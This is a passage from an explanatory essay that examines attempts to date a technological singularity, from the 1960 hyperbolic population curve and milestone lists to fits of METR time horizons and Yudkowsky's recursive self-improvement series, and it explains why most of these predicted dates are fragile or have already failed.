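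The dispute went on because the curve matched population growth well for decades. James Serrin asked in *Science* in 1975 whether doomsday was on target, and Umpleby titled his 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". He was right, since the population reached 5 billion in 1987, two years ahead of the 1960 curve.

### When did population leave the curve?

The table compares the year the fitted formula gives for each billion people with the year the world's population reached it, according to the United Nations.

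| Population | Year on the 1960 curve | Year reached | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1964 | 1960 | 4 years early |
| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 | 6 years early |
| 5 billion | 1989 | 1987 | 2 years early |
| 6 billion | 1995 | 1999 | 4 years late |
| 7 billion | 2000 | 2011 | 11 years late |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 2022 | 19 years late |

The population fell below the curve some time between 1987 and 1999, but its growth rate had fallen below the formula's earlier. From 1960 to 1974 the population grew by about 2.1% a year, while the formula gives about 1.7% for the middle of that period. From 1974 to 1987 the population grew by about 1.7% a year, while the formula gives about 2.1%. The population was still above the curve in those years, but the gap was shrinking.

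This explains much of the disagreement about when the formula failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says that the divergence became evident from the late 1970s, which fits the growth rates. Yakovenko, who compares population levels with a slightly different hyperbola, dates the divergence to after 2000. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts its start within a few years of the 1960 article. That is hard to reconcile with the original curve, because the population was then growing faster than the curve.

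By November 2026, the formula's population figures were far too high. It gives 54 billion people for the middle of 2023, when the World Bank counted 8.06 billion. It gives 179 billion for 13 November 2025 and 4.7 trillion for 1 November 2026. The world's actual population passed 8 billion in November 2022. Even if the world kept adding people as fast as it had over the previous 11 years, it had fewer than 8.4 billion on 13 November 2026.

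### Why the feedback broke

The curve failed because births fell. In 1960 the authors calculated that a stable population would require roughly halving the birth rate, to a little more than two children per family, which they thought would be extraordinarily difficult. By 2024, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Yakovenko quotes, the global fertility rate had dropped below the level that keeps a population constant, or was about to.

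Yakovenko separates the two halves of the feedback with a pair of equations. In one, the population's growth rate depends on a quantity that stands for knowledge, technology, infrastructure and living standards. In the other, the growth rate of that quantity depends on the number of people. Together they give an equation with an exponential term and a squared term, and the squared term produces the pole. The pole requires that more people produce more knowledge and that more knowledge lead to faster population growth. If people use their greater wealth for something other than larger families, the second link breaks, and the population no longer has a pole even if knowledge keeps growing.

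The blogger Scott Alexander built a broader argument on this in 2019. He credited most of its good ideas to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For most of history, he argued, people lived near subsistence. A discovery that produced more food soon led to more people, some of whom made further discoveries, so each doubling of the population took less time than the last. Then couples began to have fewer children than they could feed.

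Alexander extended the argument from population to the economy. The world economy had been doubling in less and less time, on a trend that pointed to infinite output in the early 21st century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking. He attributes this to population, which had stopped growing hyperbolically. In his account, economic growth depends on technology, and technology depends on the number of people who might invent something. Machines made up for some of the missing workers, but they couldn't invent new technology. He thought that AI might restore the feedback, because money could then buy researchers directly, with no need to wait for more people to be born and grow up.

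Alexander called the argument very speculative and admitted that parts of it depended on judging heavily transformed graphs by eye. His explanation of the population curve is still convincing, because it identifies the link that broke and the fall in births is well documented. The economic part is less secure, because even if the economy's doubling time stopped shrinking at about the time population growth slowed, a single turning point is little evidence that one caused the other. His date of 1961 for the departure from the curve is also too early, judging by growth rates.

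### Fitting the curve again

Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, repeated the fit with population estimates running from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that no single hyperbola describes the whole period. Until about 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially, multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. Growth then sped up gradually, and from about 1700 it followed a much steeper hyperbola with its pole in 2030. He attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels.

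Yakovenko's curve for the period before 1700 also has a pole, in 3130. A forecaster in 1700 with his data and method would have missed 2026 by eleven centuries. This casts doubt on the claim that Elizabeth I could have come within 110 years, and on Alexander's similar claim that economists in ancient Egypt or Rome, given the right data, would have predicted the early 21st century. *Hominid evolution* (2010) takes the older view that a single hyperbola is a fairly good approximation from the Palaeolithic onwards. Both descriptions can look right on a chart that covers many thousands of years, because Yakovenko's fourfold change in the growth constant is easy to overlook at that scale, but the change greatly affects the date of the pole.

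To find the pole, Yakovenko plotted 1/N, which is a straight line under the squared law, and looked for the year it reaches zero. His plot is nearly straight from 1800 to 2000 and then bends away. He suggests that hyperbolic growth had to end about now because its characteristic time, the number of years left until the pole, had fallen from about 300 years three centuries ago to less than a human lifetime.

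Yakovenko predicts a peak instead of a singularity. He replaces τ in the formula with √(τ² + 32²), which is almost the same as τ when the pole is centuries away but never falls below 32 years. The population then reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and declines to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's maximum is about 170 million above the 2023 count, or roughly two years of growth at the pace of the previous decade, so the population has probably passed it already.

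The 2030 pole depends partly on the formula Yakovenko used for the peak, so its closeness to the original 2026 is weak confirmation of that date. *Hominid evolution* puts the pole at about 2040 and finds good agreement with the data before 2000. Johansen and Sornette, whose work Yakovenko discusses, tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000 and obtained exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, all fairly close to the 1 given by the squared law. Yakovenko prefers 2030 because his square-root formula can't fit the years since 2000 with a later pole. A different formula for how the growth ended could favour a different pole, and his already seems to have put the maximum too low.

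## Why do other fitted curves give different dates?

Besides the curve in the 1960 paper, other people have fitted curves to lists of historical turning points, to measures of AI progress and to METR's time horizons, and the poles they found range from 1921 to 2034. Most of that range comes from choices that have little to do with the quality of the data, such as which events to put on a list or how sharply to let a curve bend.

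### Kurzweil's milestones and Korotayev's hyperbola

Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) puts the singularity in 2045. According to Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, Kurzweil very crudely compared the processing power of neurons in the brain with that of transistors in computers to work out when computers would overtake people. Kelly gives the result as about 2040. The book also contains charts called "Countdown to Singularity", on which turning points from the first stars to the Internet come closer and closer together, but Kurzweil didn't get the date from them.

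Much like Eder, Kurzweil used computing power as the driver and the human brain as the threshold. Computers have since fallen behind his schedule. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a commentary on his forecasts, reports that a thousand dollars should have bought about 10^16 operations per second in 2023, but that the actual figure in Kurzweil's own data was 100 times lower. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that shortfall delays the date by ten years.

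In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev of HSE University in Moscow calculated the date that the turning points themselves would give. He used the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis's list, which is behind one of Kurzweil's charts. Kurzweil's version has 27 milestones. It starts with the first stars, 10 billion years ago, and includes the origin of life, the first mammals and the invention of agriculture. The last entry is the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dated to five years before 2000.

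For each milestone, Korotayev took the number of years until the next one and divided one by it, which gives a rate in milestones per year. For example, Modis put the industrial revolution in 1775 and modern physics in 1900, so the rate in 1775 was one milestone per 125 years. Korotayev then used least squares to find the hyperbola that best matched these rates:

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year)^1.003

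The exponent is so close to 1 that he dropped it. Under the simplified formula, the rate doubles each time the time left until 2029 halves. Milestones occurred roughly once every thousand years around AD 1, and roughly once a century around 1829.

The hyperbola accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates, while the best exponential accounts for only 28%. Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential, but Korotayev pointed out that an exponential has no singularity. He also pointed out that Kurzweil's own milestones fit a curve whose singularity falls 16 years before the date in Kurzweil's book.

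### The few milestones that set the date

The 99.9% makes 2029 look much more certain than it is. Moving the pole from 2029 to 2045 changes its distance from the invention of agriculture by about 0.15%, and its distance from the first stars by less than two parts in a billion. The ancient milestones make the fit look excellent, but only the most recent ones can distinguish one decade from another.

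In Korotayev's simplified formula, the pole comes 2.054 intervals after each milestone. If the milestones followed the formula exactly, they would all give 2029. The table shows the date that each of the last six usable milestones gives.

| Milestone | Modis's date | Years to the next | Pole it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, city states, Buddha | about 440 BCE | 997 | 1611 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 560 | 901 | 2411 |
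| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

The fitted date of 2029 is a compromise between values like these. The last row depends on Modis's date of 1995 for the Internet and the genome. If he had chosen 2000, the interval would be 50 years and the implied pole would be 2053. The Internet didn't arrive on any particular day, but someone would have to date its arrival to within a day and a half to get a pole from that row to within three days.

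### Panov's list

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list of 20 turning points, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc and the globalisation of information in 1991. Applied to this list, Korotayev's method gives a pole in 2027, with an exponent of 1.01 and an equally close fit. Korotayev republished both results, with little change, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* in 2025.

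Panov had already calculated a date of 2004 from his own list. He assumed that each phase of history was shorter than the one before by a constant factor, which he estimated at 2.67. Phases that shrink this way add up to a finite length of time, which gives a definite end date. The 23-year difference between 2004 and 2027 comes from the method, since both men used the same list.

Korotayev mentions several other attempts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams got 1921 from one version of his calculation and 2025 from another. In 1976 Rein Taagepera found a pole in 2005 for the size of the world economy, and in 2001 Sergey Grinchenko found one in 1981 for a series of evolutionary turning points. The full set of dates covers more than a century, though someone who hears only about 2025, 2027 and 2029 might conclude that independent methods agree on the late 2020s.

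### Are the two lists independent?

One objection to all such lists is that somebody has to decide what goes on them. Korotayev wrote that he had many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their turning points, and that he took their work seriously only after finding that almost the same formula fitted both lists.

He argues that Modis and Panov worked independently. Each told him he had not known of the other's list. They had no sources in common. Modis relied on Western works published in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists. Only one turning point, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten entries and Panov has seven, and they match only loosely.

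This is good evidence that neither man copied the other, but both could have made the same kind of error. Historians divide the recent past more finely than the distant past because more evidence survives and because recent events matter more to them. If someone chose events 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago, the intervals would be 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years, and the rates would fit a perfect hyperbola with its pole in the present. The constant in the formula's numerator would be exactly 2, close to the values of about 2.1 and 1.9 from Korotayev's two lists.

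This kind of bias could therefore produce most of the pattern without any real acceleration. It would put the pole at about 2000, when the men compiled their lists, rather than in 2027 or 2029. That difference might reflect something real, but it depends on the same few recent intervals.

Korotayev did not take the closeness of the dates very seriously, and wrote that "there is a very high degree of coincidence here". But he thought the similarity between the milestone formula and the 1960 population formula had a cause. He cited calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that the population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between successive turning points, while the intervals shrank by about the same factor. If that is right, the rate of turning points is proportional to the number of people, and both should have the same pole.

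But the population stopped growing hyperbolically decades ago, so the rate of turning points should have stopped growing that way too. Korotayev, who calculated the 2029 date, accepts this and does not expect a singularity then. He interprets the pole as a sign that acceleration is about to end, and thinks that the slowdown began around 1973.

### Modis's S-curve

Modis also rejects the singularity that Kurzweil drew from his list. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, with a rate that depends on both how much growth has already happened and how much room is left. By his calculation, an exponential that matches the start of an S-curve is only 15% too high when the S-curve has reached 13% of its final level.

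One of Modis's examples is the total amount of oil produced in the United States. From 1859 to 1951 an exponential fitted the figures about as well as an S-curve, but after that the exponential fitted worse and worse. Modis also accused Kurzweil and his followers of neglecting precise definitions, careful checks of the data and estimates of uncertainty.

His own S-curves haven't been reliable either. In the same chapter he wrote that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but about nine in ten Americans use it today. He also fitted an S-curve to the world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. When he later fitted data since 1950, he got about 9 billion.

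Modis and Korotayev fitted curves to the same quantity. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis assumed that every milestone was equally important, and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity each milestone adds is therefore a constant divided by that time, which is Korotayev's rate in different units.

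The curves differ because Korotayev plotted the rate against the date, while Modis plotted added complexity against the milestone's number in the list. If each interval between milestones is half the previous one, added complexity doubles with every milestone, which appears as exponential growth on Modis's chart and as a hyperbola on Korotayev's. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that Modis's data can look like the first half of an S-curve or like a series of events leading to a singularity. Modis tried both an exponential and an S-curve, and chose the S-curve because of the quality of the fits and "common sense".

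The two curves predicted different dates for the next milestones. Twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported in an update that the exponential had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The intervals between these dates, counting from 1995, are 13, 7 and 3 years. If the intervals kept halving, the milestones would converge around 2021, so Modis's exponential implies a pole about eight years before Korotayev's.

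The S-curve put the next milestone around 2033, and Modis (2022) expected the one after that around 2078. He thought the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He then drew up a new list of 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counted AI as the latest milestone and moved the next one to 2050–2052. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dated the AI milestone to 2023.

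Neither Korotayev's hyperbola nor Modis's S-curve predicted the 2023 date for the AI milestone. The hyperbola put the next milestone after 1995 around 2012, 11 years too early, and the S-curve put it around 2033, ten years too late. If AI belongs on the list of milestones, it came 28 years after the Internet, and the 1995 milestone by itself implies a pole around 2053.

The new list also shows how much the dates and order of milestones can change. In 2002 Modis had *Homo sapiens* emerging 555,000 years ago and people domesticating fire 325,000 years ago. In 2026 he put fire first, at 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. Changing the dates of such old events barely affects the predicted date. The date chosen for the arrival of AI affects it a great deal, and that arrival is no easier to define than the domestication of fire. Modis acknowledges that choosing milestones is subjective,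 although he checked his choices against those of Nobel laureates and other scientists. He calls the method a rough guide and says that treating all milestones as equally important is a simplification.

### A Tuesday in 2034

In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Cam Pedersen (2026) calculated a pole to the millisecond, on Tuesday, 18 July 2034, and put a countdown to it on his website. He was half joking ("I am aware this is unhinged"), but he explained his method clearly and was open about its weaknesses.

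He collected five series of data:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of language models' knowledge;
- the number of tokens (pieces of text that a model processes) that a dollar buys;
- the time between releases of leading models;
- the number of papers about "emergence", meaning unexpected new abilities in AI systems, posted over twelve months on the research site arXiv;
- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot.

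After putting the series on a common scale from 0 to 1, he fitted this formula to each:

y = k / (pole − t) + c

Each series had its own k and c, but all five shared one pole. Pedersen tried a series of possible dates for the pole and calculated the best k and c for each date. The date with the smallest total error was always the latest one his search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant pole is almost a straight line, and a straight line fitted most of the series best.

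He therefore counted a series only if its fit was best at some finite date and got worse on either side. Only the papers on emergence met this condition, so removing any other series did not change the date. Without the papers, the date moved back to the edge of the range he searched.

A reader then pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them, ran the calculation again and got the same date to the millisecond. As Pedersen said himself, the MMLU scores had no influence on the date. Any other MMLU scores without a peak of their own would also have left it unchanged, so getting the same date again is not evidence that the result is robust.

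The rule also makes it easier to find a date by chance. Suppose five series have no real pole, but random noise gives each a 10% chance of showing a peak. The chance that at least one will produce a date is then 41%. Adding more series, which Pedersen suggested for a proper study, would increase that chance unless he also required several of them to agree.

A more basic problem is that the test can't distinguish a pole from ordinary exponential growth. A hyperbola with a nearby pole curves upward, while one with a distant pole is nearly straight, so any series that curves upward will favour a finite date. Over a short period, we can estimate which date by matching how quickly the slopes of the two curves increase. For an exponential with doubling time D, the slope grows at a relative rate of ln 2/D. For a hyperbola, it grows at 2 divided by the time left until the pole. Setting these equal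 gives:

time left until the pole = 2D / ln 2 ≈ 2.9 D

If the number of papers simply doubled every four years, the test would find a pole about eleven and a half years after the middle of the data.

Pedersen's treatment of prices has the opposite effect. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar because one very cheap model would otherwise have dominated the fit. But taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line, which removes the curvature that the test is meant to detect. Without the logarithm, the price series might have affected the date.

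This also weakens Pedersen's partly joking conclusion that machines were improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them was accelerating. A straight line in the logarithm of tokens per dollar means that tokens per dollar are growing exponentially. MMLU scores can't rise above 100%, so they have to flatten out however good the models become.

Pedersen listed many of the other weaknesses. He said the date was really "the date when AI emergence research goes vertical", and he didn't know whether excitement in the field comes before or after progress. The Copilot series had only two data points, which a formula with two adjustable numbers will always fit perfectly. He expected the curve to bend before the pole, either because interest levels off or because something happens that the model can't represent.

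### A hyperbola for METR's time horizons

The time horizon is a more direct measure of what AI can do than a count of papers. In 2025, after METR had measured OpenAI's GPT-5, a user of the forum LessWrong fitted a hyperbola to the results. Valentin2026 (2025), in *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, took the idea from physics, where some quantities shoot up towards infinity as a material approaches a sudden change of state. His formula for the time horizon H was:

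H = A / (pole − t)^q

The exponent q controls how sharply the curve bends. To find the growth law behind the formula, we first differentiate it:

dH/dt = qA / (pole − t)^(q+1)

The original formula also gives the time left as (A/H)^(1/q). Substituting this for (pole − t) leaves:

dH/dt = kH^(1+1/q), where k = q / A^(1/q)

This is the growth law of the 1960 population paper, with q as the exponent. A larger q again means weaker feedback, so the same data give a later pole:

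| q | Growth is proportional to | Pole | Time from a one-month horizon to the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H^2 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | H^1.5 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days |
| 3 | H^1.33 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | H^1.25 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days |
| 5 | H^1.2 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days |

Each step in q delays the pole by about six months. Valentin2026 found that higher values fitted the data better, but he didn't want to go above 3 for two reasons. First, exponents of this kind in physics are usually around 1. Second, he thought that a model able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability should be able to do any intellectual task a person can, so the pole should come at most a few months after the horizon reaches a month.

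He attributed the second idea to Nikola Jurkovic of METR. Someone who appears to be Jurkovic replied under the post that he hadn't meant this. He said his claim was that simply extending the trend would give horizons of at least a month by the end of the decade, and that he himself expected much longer ones. Without that argument, the analogy with physics is the only reason to keep q at 3 or below.

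Valentin2026 reports that the pole for q = 3 falls within two days of 13 November 2026, the 1960 date for population. With q at 2 or 4, the gap would be more than six months.

### Raw values and logarithms

The case for the hyperbola was that it fitted METR's data better than an exponential. Valentin2026 reported that even with q = 1, its average squared error was only a third as large. Another user, gjm, looked at his code and found that he had fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms.

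Fitting to raw values and fitting to logarithms penalise different errors. Suppose a curve predicts 4 minutes for a model whose horizon is 2 minutes, and 150 minutes for a model whose horizon is 100. With raw values, the errors are 2 and 50 minutes, and the second counts 625 times as much as the first once squared. With logarithms, the first error is larger, because the prediction is twice the true value instead of one and a half times. A curve fitted to logarithms therefore tends to miss the longest horizons by more minutes. Valentin2026 compared the curves by their errors in raw values, which put the exponential at a disadvantage.

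When gjm fitted both curves to the raw values, the exponential had a total error of 0.107, compared with 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. In another run, the hyperbola's error was 0.209. The hyperbola also did worse when gjm fitted both curves to logarithms. Valentin2026 checked the correction, agreed completely and added a note about the error at the top of his post. He still thought his reasons for expecting a hyperbola were sound, but wrote that there was no experimental confirmation so far.

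### The dates that have passed

The dates of the first three poles in the table have passed. The formula gives an infinite time horizon at the pole, so a model would be able to complete software tasks of any length. Valentin2026 didn't equate this with a technological singularity, because a model could do everything a professional software engineer does and still be unable to make a research breakthrough.

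The curve with q = 1 failed almost immediately, as METR measured a horizon of only a few hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later in November 2025. On the curve with q = 2, the horizon reaches a month in early April 2026 and infinity on 6 May. Even the top of METR's range for Claude Mythos Preview, which it published that month, was only 55 hours. This counts strongly against the curve, although measurements that high are unreliable.

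METR's tasks were too short to test the curve with q = 3 directly in its last months. However, the curve gives a horizon of about 40 years of working time by 1 November 2026, and models that could do 40 years of an expert's work should have done better on the tasks requiring judgment in METR's update that month.

Earlier in the year, METR's measurements were hardly precise enough to distinguish the curves. For early February 2026, the hyperbola with q = 2 gives a horizon of about 21 hours, the one with q = 3 about 10 hours, and gjm's exponential about 6 hours. All three fall within METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. The comparison is rough because METR had revised its method after the curves were fitted.

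The failed dates rule out these particular fits but not hyperbolic growth in general. Refitting the formula with the newer measurements could give a later date. The failures also don't show that gjm's exponential was right. It gives about 8 hours for April 2026, while METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

In 2025, gjm fitted METR's data with an exponential, a double exponential (whose growth rate itself grows exponentially) and an S-curve. On a chart, all three fitted about equally well. The double exponential had nearly the same error as the exponential. The S-curve had a smaller error, as a formula with more adjustable numbers usually does. Even then, gjm warned against using any of these curves for long-range predictions.

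In the exponential fit, the horizon doubles every 137 days and reaches one working month in December 2027. The double exponential reaches one month sooner, but neither curve becomes infinite at a finite date. The S-curve may level off before reaching one month.

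## What date follows if AI research speeds itself up?

If AI systems carry out AI research, each improvement could shorten the wait for the next one. Someone who knew when this loop would start, how long the first improvement would take and how much each improvement would shorten the next wait could add up the waits to get a date. This calculation would explain what causes the pole, which fitting a curve to a list of milestones does not.

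### Good's argument

The idea that AI research could speed itself up goes back to Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that once a machine surpassed people at designing machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good didn't specify how long the machine would take to design its successor, or how much better the successor would be. If the first redesign took a year and each later one took twice as long as the last, the machines would keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion.

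Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first machine in the twentieth century, and Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good* lists this among failed predictions. He couldn't use the feedback loop to date that machine, because people would have to build it themselves.

### Yudkowsky's calculation

Yudkowsky added the missing rate in November 1996, in a message to the Extropians' mailing list. Yudkowsky wrote that computing power doubles every two years, but that if computers do the research, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Each doubling makes the researchers twice as fast, so the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. These times add up to four years, so computing power goes to infinity four years after computers match human researchers. Two days later Yudkowsky (1996) announced an essay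 on the subject, *Staring into the Singularity*.

A calendar date also depends on when the loop starts. Yudkowsky (1996) estimated this from hardware figures in *Nanotechnology*, a letter to someone *Fortune* had interviewed. He put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and the computers of the day at 10^12, and this time he used a doubling time of 18 months. Closing that gap, a factor of 100,000, takes 16.6 doublings, or just under 25 years. Computers would match the brain in late 2021, and the series, which now adds up to three years, would end in late 2024. Yudkowsky rounded this to "approximately 2025".

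He had changed the doubling time from two years to 18 months within twelve days. With the same hardware figures and a doubling time of two years, the singularity would come in early 2034, more than nine years later than with 18 months.

The essay's date also changed between versions. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quoted in 1998, computers reach human equivalence around 2035, which puts the singularity around 2039. Papworth's 2005 blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, copies a version of the opening in which computing speeds match the human brain in 2021, which puts the singularity around 2025. Both versions add four years for the same series of halving steps, so the 14-year difference comes from the hardware forecast.

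The forecast in Yudkowsky's letter depended on Moore's law holding for 25 years. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom doubted that the law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen. The letter's date for the hardware was still a good forecast, since IBM's Summit supercomputer passed 10^17 operations per second in 2018, three years ahead of the letter's schedule. But computers didn't take over the research at that point, so the letter's date for the start of the loop was wrong.

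### What if each step takes more than half as long?

Suppose the first doubling takes a time D, and each later one takes a fraction r of the one before. The total is

D + Dr + Dr² + … = D / (1 − r)

as long as r is less than 1. Yudkowsky's series has D = 2 years and r = 0.5. The table keeps the two-year first step and changes only r.

| r | Time to the pole | Delay if r is 0.01 higher |
|---|---|---|
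| 0.5 | 4 years | 30 days |
| 0.6 | 5 years | 47 days |
| 0.8 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 0.9 | 20 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.95 | 40 years | 10 years |
| 1 | no pole | – |

When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, as with the machines that need twice as long for each redesign.

To predict the pole to within three days, a forecaster would need to know r to within about 0.001 if r is 0.5, and to within 0.00004 if r is 0.9. Overestimating D, the length of the first step, by one day makes the predicted pole two days late if r is 0.5 and ten days late if r is 0.9. An error in the starting date shifts the prediction by the same number of days.

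A small r makes the predicted date less sensitive to how much growth counts as the singularity. At r = 0.5, computing power has grown about a thousandfold after ten doublings, and only 1.4 days remain until the pole. Forecasters who disagree about whether the singularity requires a thousandfold or a billionfold increase would therefore name dates less than two days apart. At r = 0.9, ten doublings take 13 years and another seven remain, so the choice of threshold matters much more.

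If each step takes half as long as the last, though, the steps soon become impossibly short. Yudkowsky's twentieth doubling would take two minutes, and no one could design, make and install new chips in that time. Software can change faster, but testing a new training method still means running it. If the steps can't shrink below some minimum length, growth becomes exponential and the pole disappears. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes such a path.

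### Hanson's objections

Hanson had raised the problem of r before Yudkowsky summed his series. He argued that whether smarter beings improve themselves faster depends on how quickly the task gets harder as they get smarter. It could get harder so fast that each step takes longer than the last, and he said people knew far too little to rule this out. Yudkowsky answered with his series, which he thought would outpace any increase in the task's difficulty. The next day Hanson replied that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that the claim about subjective years needed a more detailed argument.

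Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took Yudkowsky to mean that the doubling time depends on how much thinking goes into computer hardware. If so, he argued, the history of computing should show it. But over the previous half century, the doubling time hadn't changed in proportion to the number of people working on hardware. He also didn't expect a proportional change if that number doubled the following year.

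Yudkowsky conceded that the series was an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument", and that he had no justification for assuming that the 18-month doubling would continue for ever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. But he still regarded the series as a minimum, because it counted only faster thinking and left out better thinking, nanotechnology and quantum computing. Hanson disagreed that it was a minimum, since it might be "greatly optimistic" in other respects.

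Hanson was right about this. Leaving out some sources of speedup makes the estimate too slow, but assuming r = 0.5 may make it much too fast. Nobody had shown which error was larger.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky also forecast that he could build an AI more capable than a human within five years if he had a computer as powerful as a brain and the help of a Manhattan Project. The singularity would follow "somewhere between one hour and one year later". The upper limit of that range is almost 9,000 times the lower limit.

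Yudkowsky later took a position close to Hanson's on hardware. In his essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagines that engineers at the chipmaker Intel are given computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they can't copy the design. He didn't believe that Moore's law would then run ten times as fast, with a doubling every 1.8 months. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 report on Good's thesis, identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much further a mind can improve itself by using the improvements it has already made.

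### From r to the returns on research

To express those returns, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard economic model of innovation and applies it to algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing it takes to train an AI model to a given level of performance. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

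The important quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Let E be the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to the efficiency already achieved. If E is constant and nothing else changes, efficiency A follows

dA/dt = cA^E

where c is a constant. Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(E − 1), so each doubling takes

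r = 2^(1 − E)

times as long as the last. Yudkowsky's halving corresponds to E = 2, the same squared law that von Foerster and his colleagues found for population. An r of 0.9 corresponds to an E of only 1.15. At E = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it gradually fizzles out. Cunningham and colleagues call growth above 1 a "self-sustaining acceleration", because it would speed up even if nobody added researchers or computers.

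In their basic model of AI, E is the sum of two feedbacks. The first is the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to past ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The second feedback comes from AI itself, as better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models find better algorithms. Its strength is the product of the elasticities of those two effects. If the first feedback were 0.4, for instance, the second would have to exceed 0.6 for the acceleration to sustain itself, and reach 1.6 to produce Yudkowsky's series.

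This also shows why Good was wrong to say that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if a machine could do everything that human researchers do, at the same cost, E could still be below 1. Each machine would then design a better one, but the improvements would arrive more and more slowly.

*Why AI may not foom* argues that Yudkowsky's comparison of self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction gives little insight into how long self-improvement would take. If each splitting atom sets off 1.0006 others on average, the reaction needs about 1,160 generations to double. If a generation of AI research took a minute, doubling would take 19 hours, and if it took a month, 96 years. A forecaster who knew that self-improvement was strong enough to explode would still need to know how long each generation takes.

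The answer also depends on what we count as improvement. A post on CITP, a Princeton blog, shows the best chess programs' ratings rising in an almost straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms grew exponentially. In exponential growth, each doubling takes as long as the last, so r is 1 if we measure computing power. When something grows in a straight line from zero, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so r is about 2 if we measure ratings.

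Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem, because the scale they use for capability cancels out when they multiply the two elasticities in the AI loop. The scale still matters for predicting when AI will transform the world. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without the broad ones, with little effect on economic growth.

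### Loops that stall

E can change as AI improves. Suppose two processes each account for half the computation used in training, and AI can speed up only one of them. Even if that process followed Yudkowsky's series and eventually needed no computation, the total would fall only by half. Efficiency would double and then stop improving until someone found a way to speed up the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. A forecaster who measured r during one would calculate a date for a pole that does not occur.

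Other shortages could weaken the loop in the same way. Experiments need computing power. They used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. AI agents that write code ten times as fast would still have to wait for the results. AI may also lack the judgment to choose promising problems, or run short of good data. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more agents and computing will bring more repetition and waste, and that in hindsight progress will look more linear than exponential.

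Money could relieve some of these shortages. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more computers and data to make models still more capable. Including these loops adds further feedbacks to the sum and requires estimates of five more elasticities. Cunningham and colleagues expect these larger loops to work more slowly.

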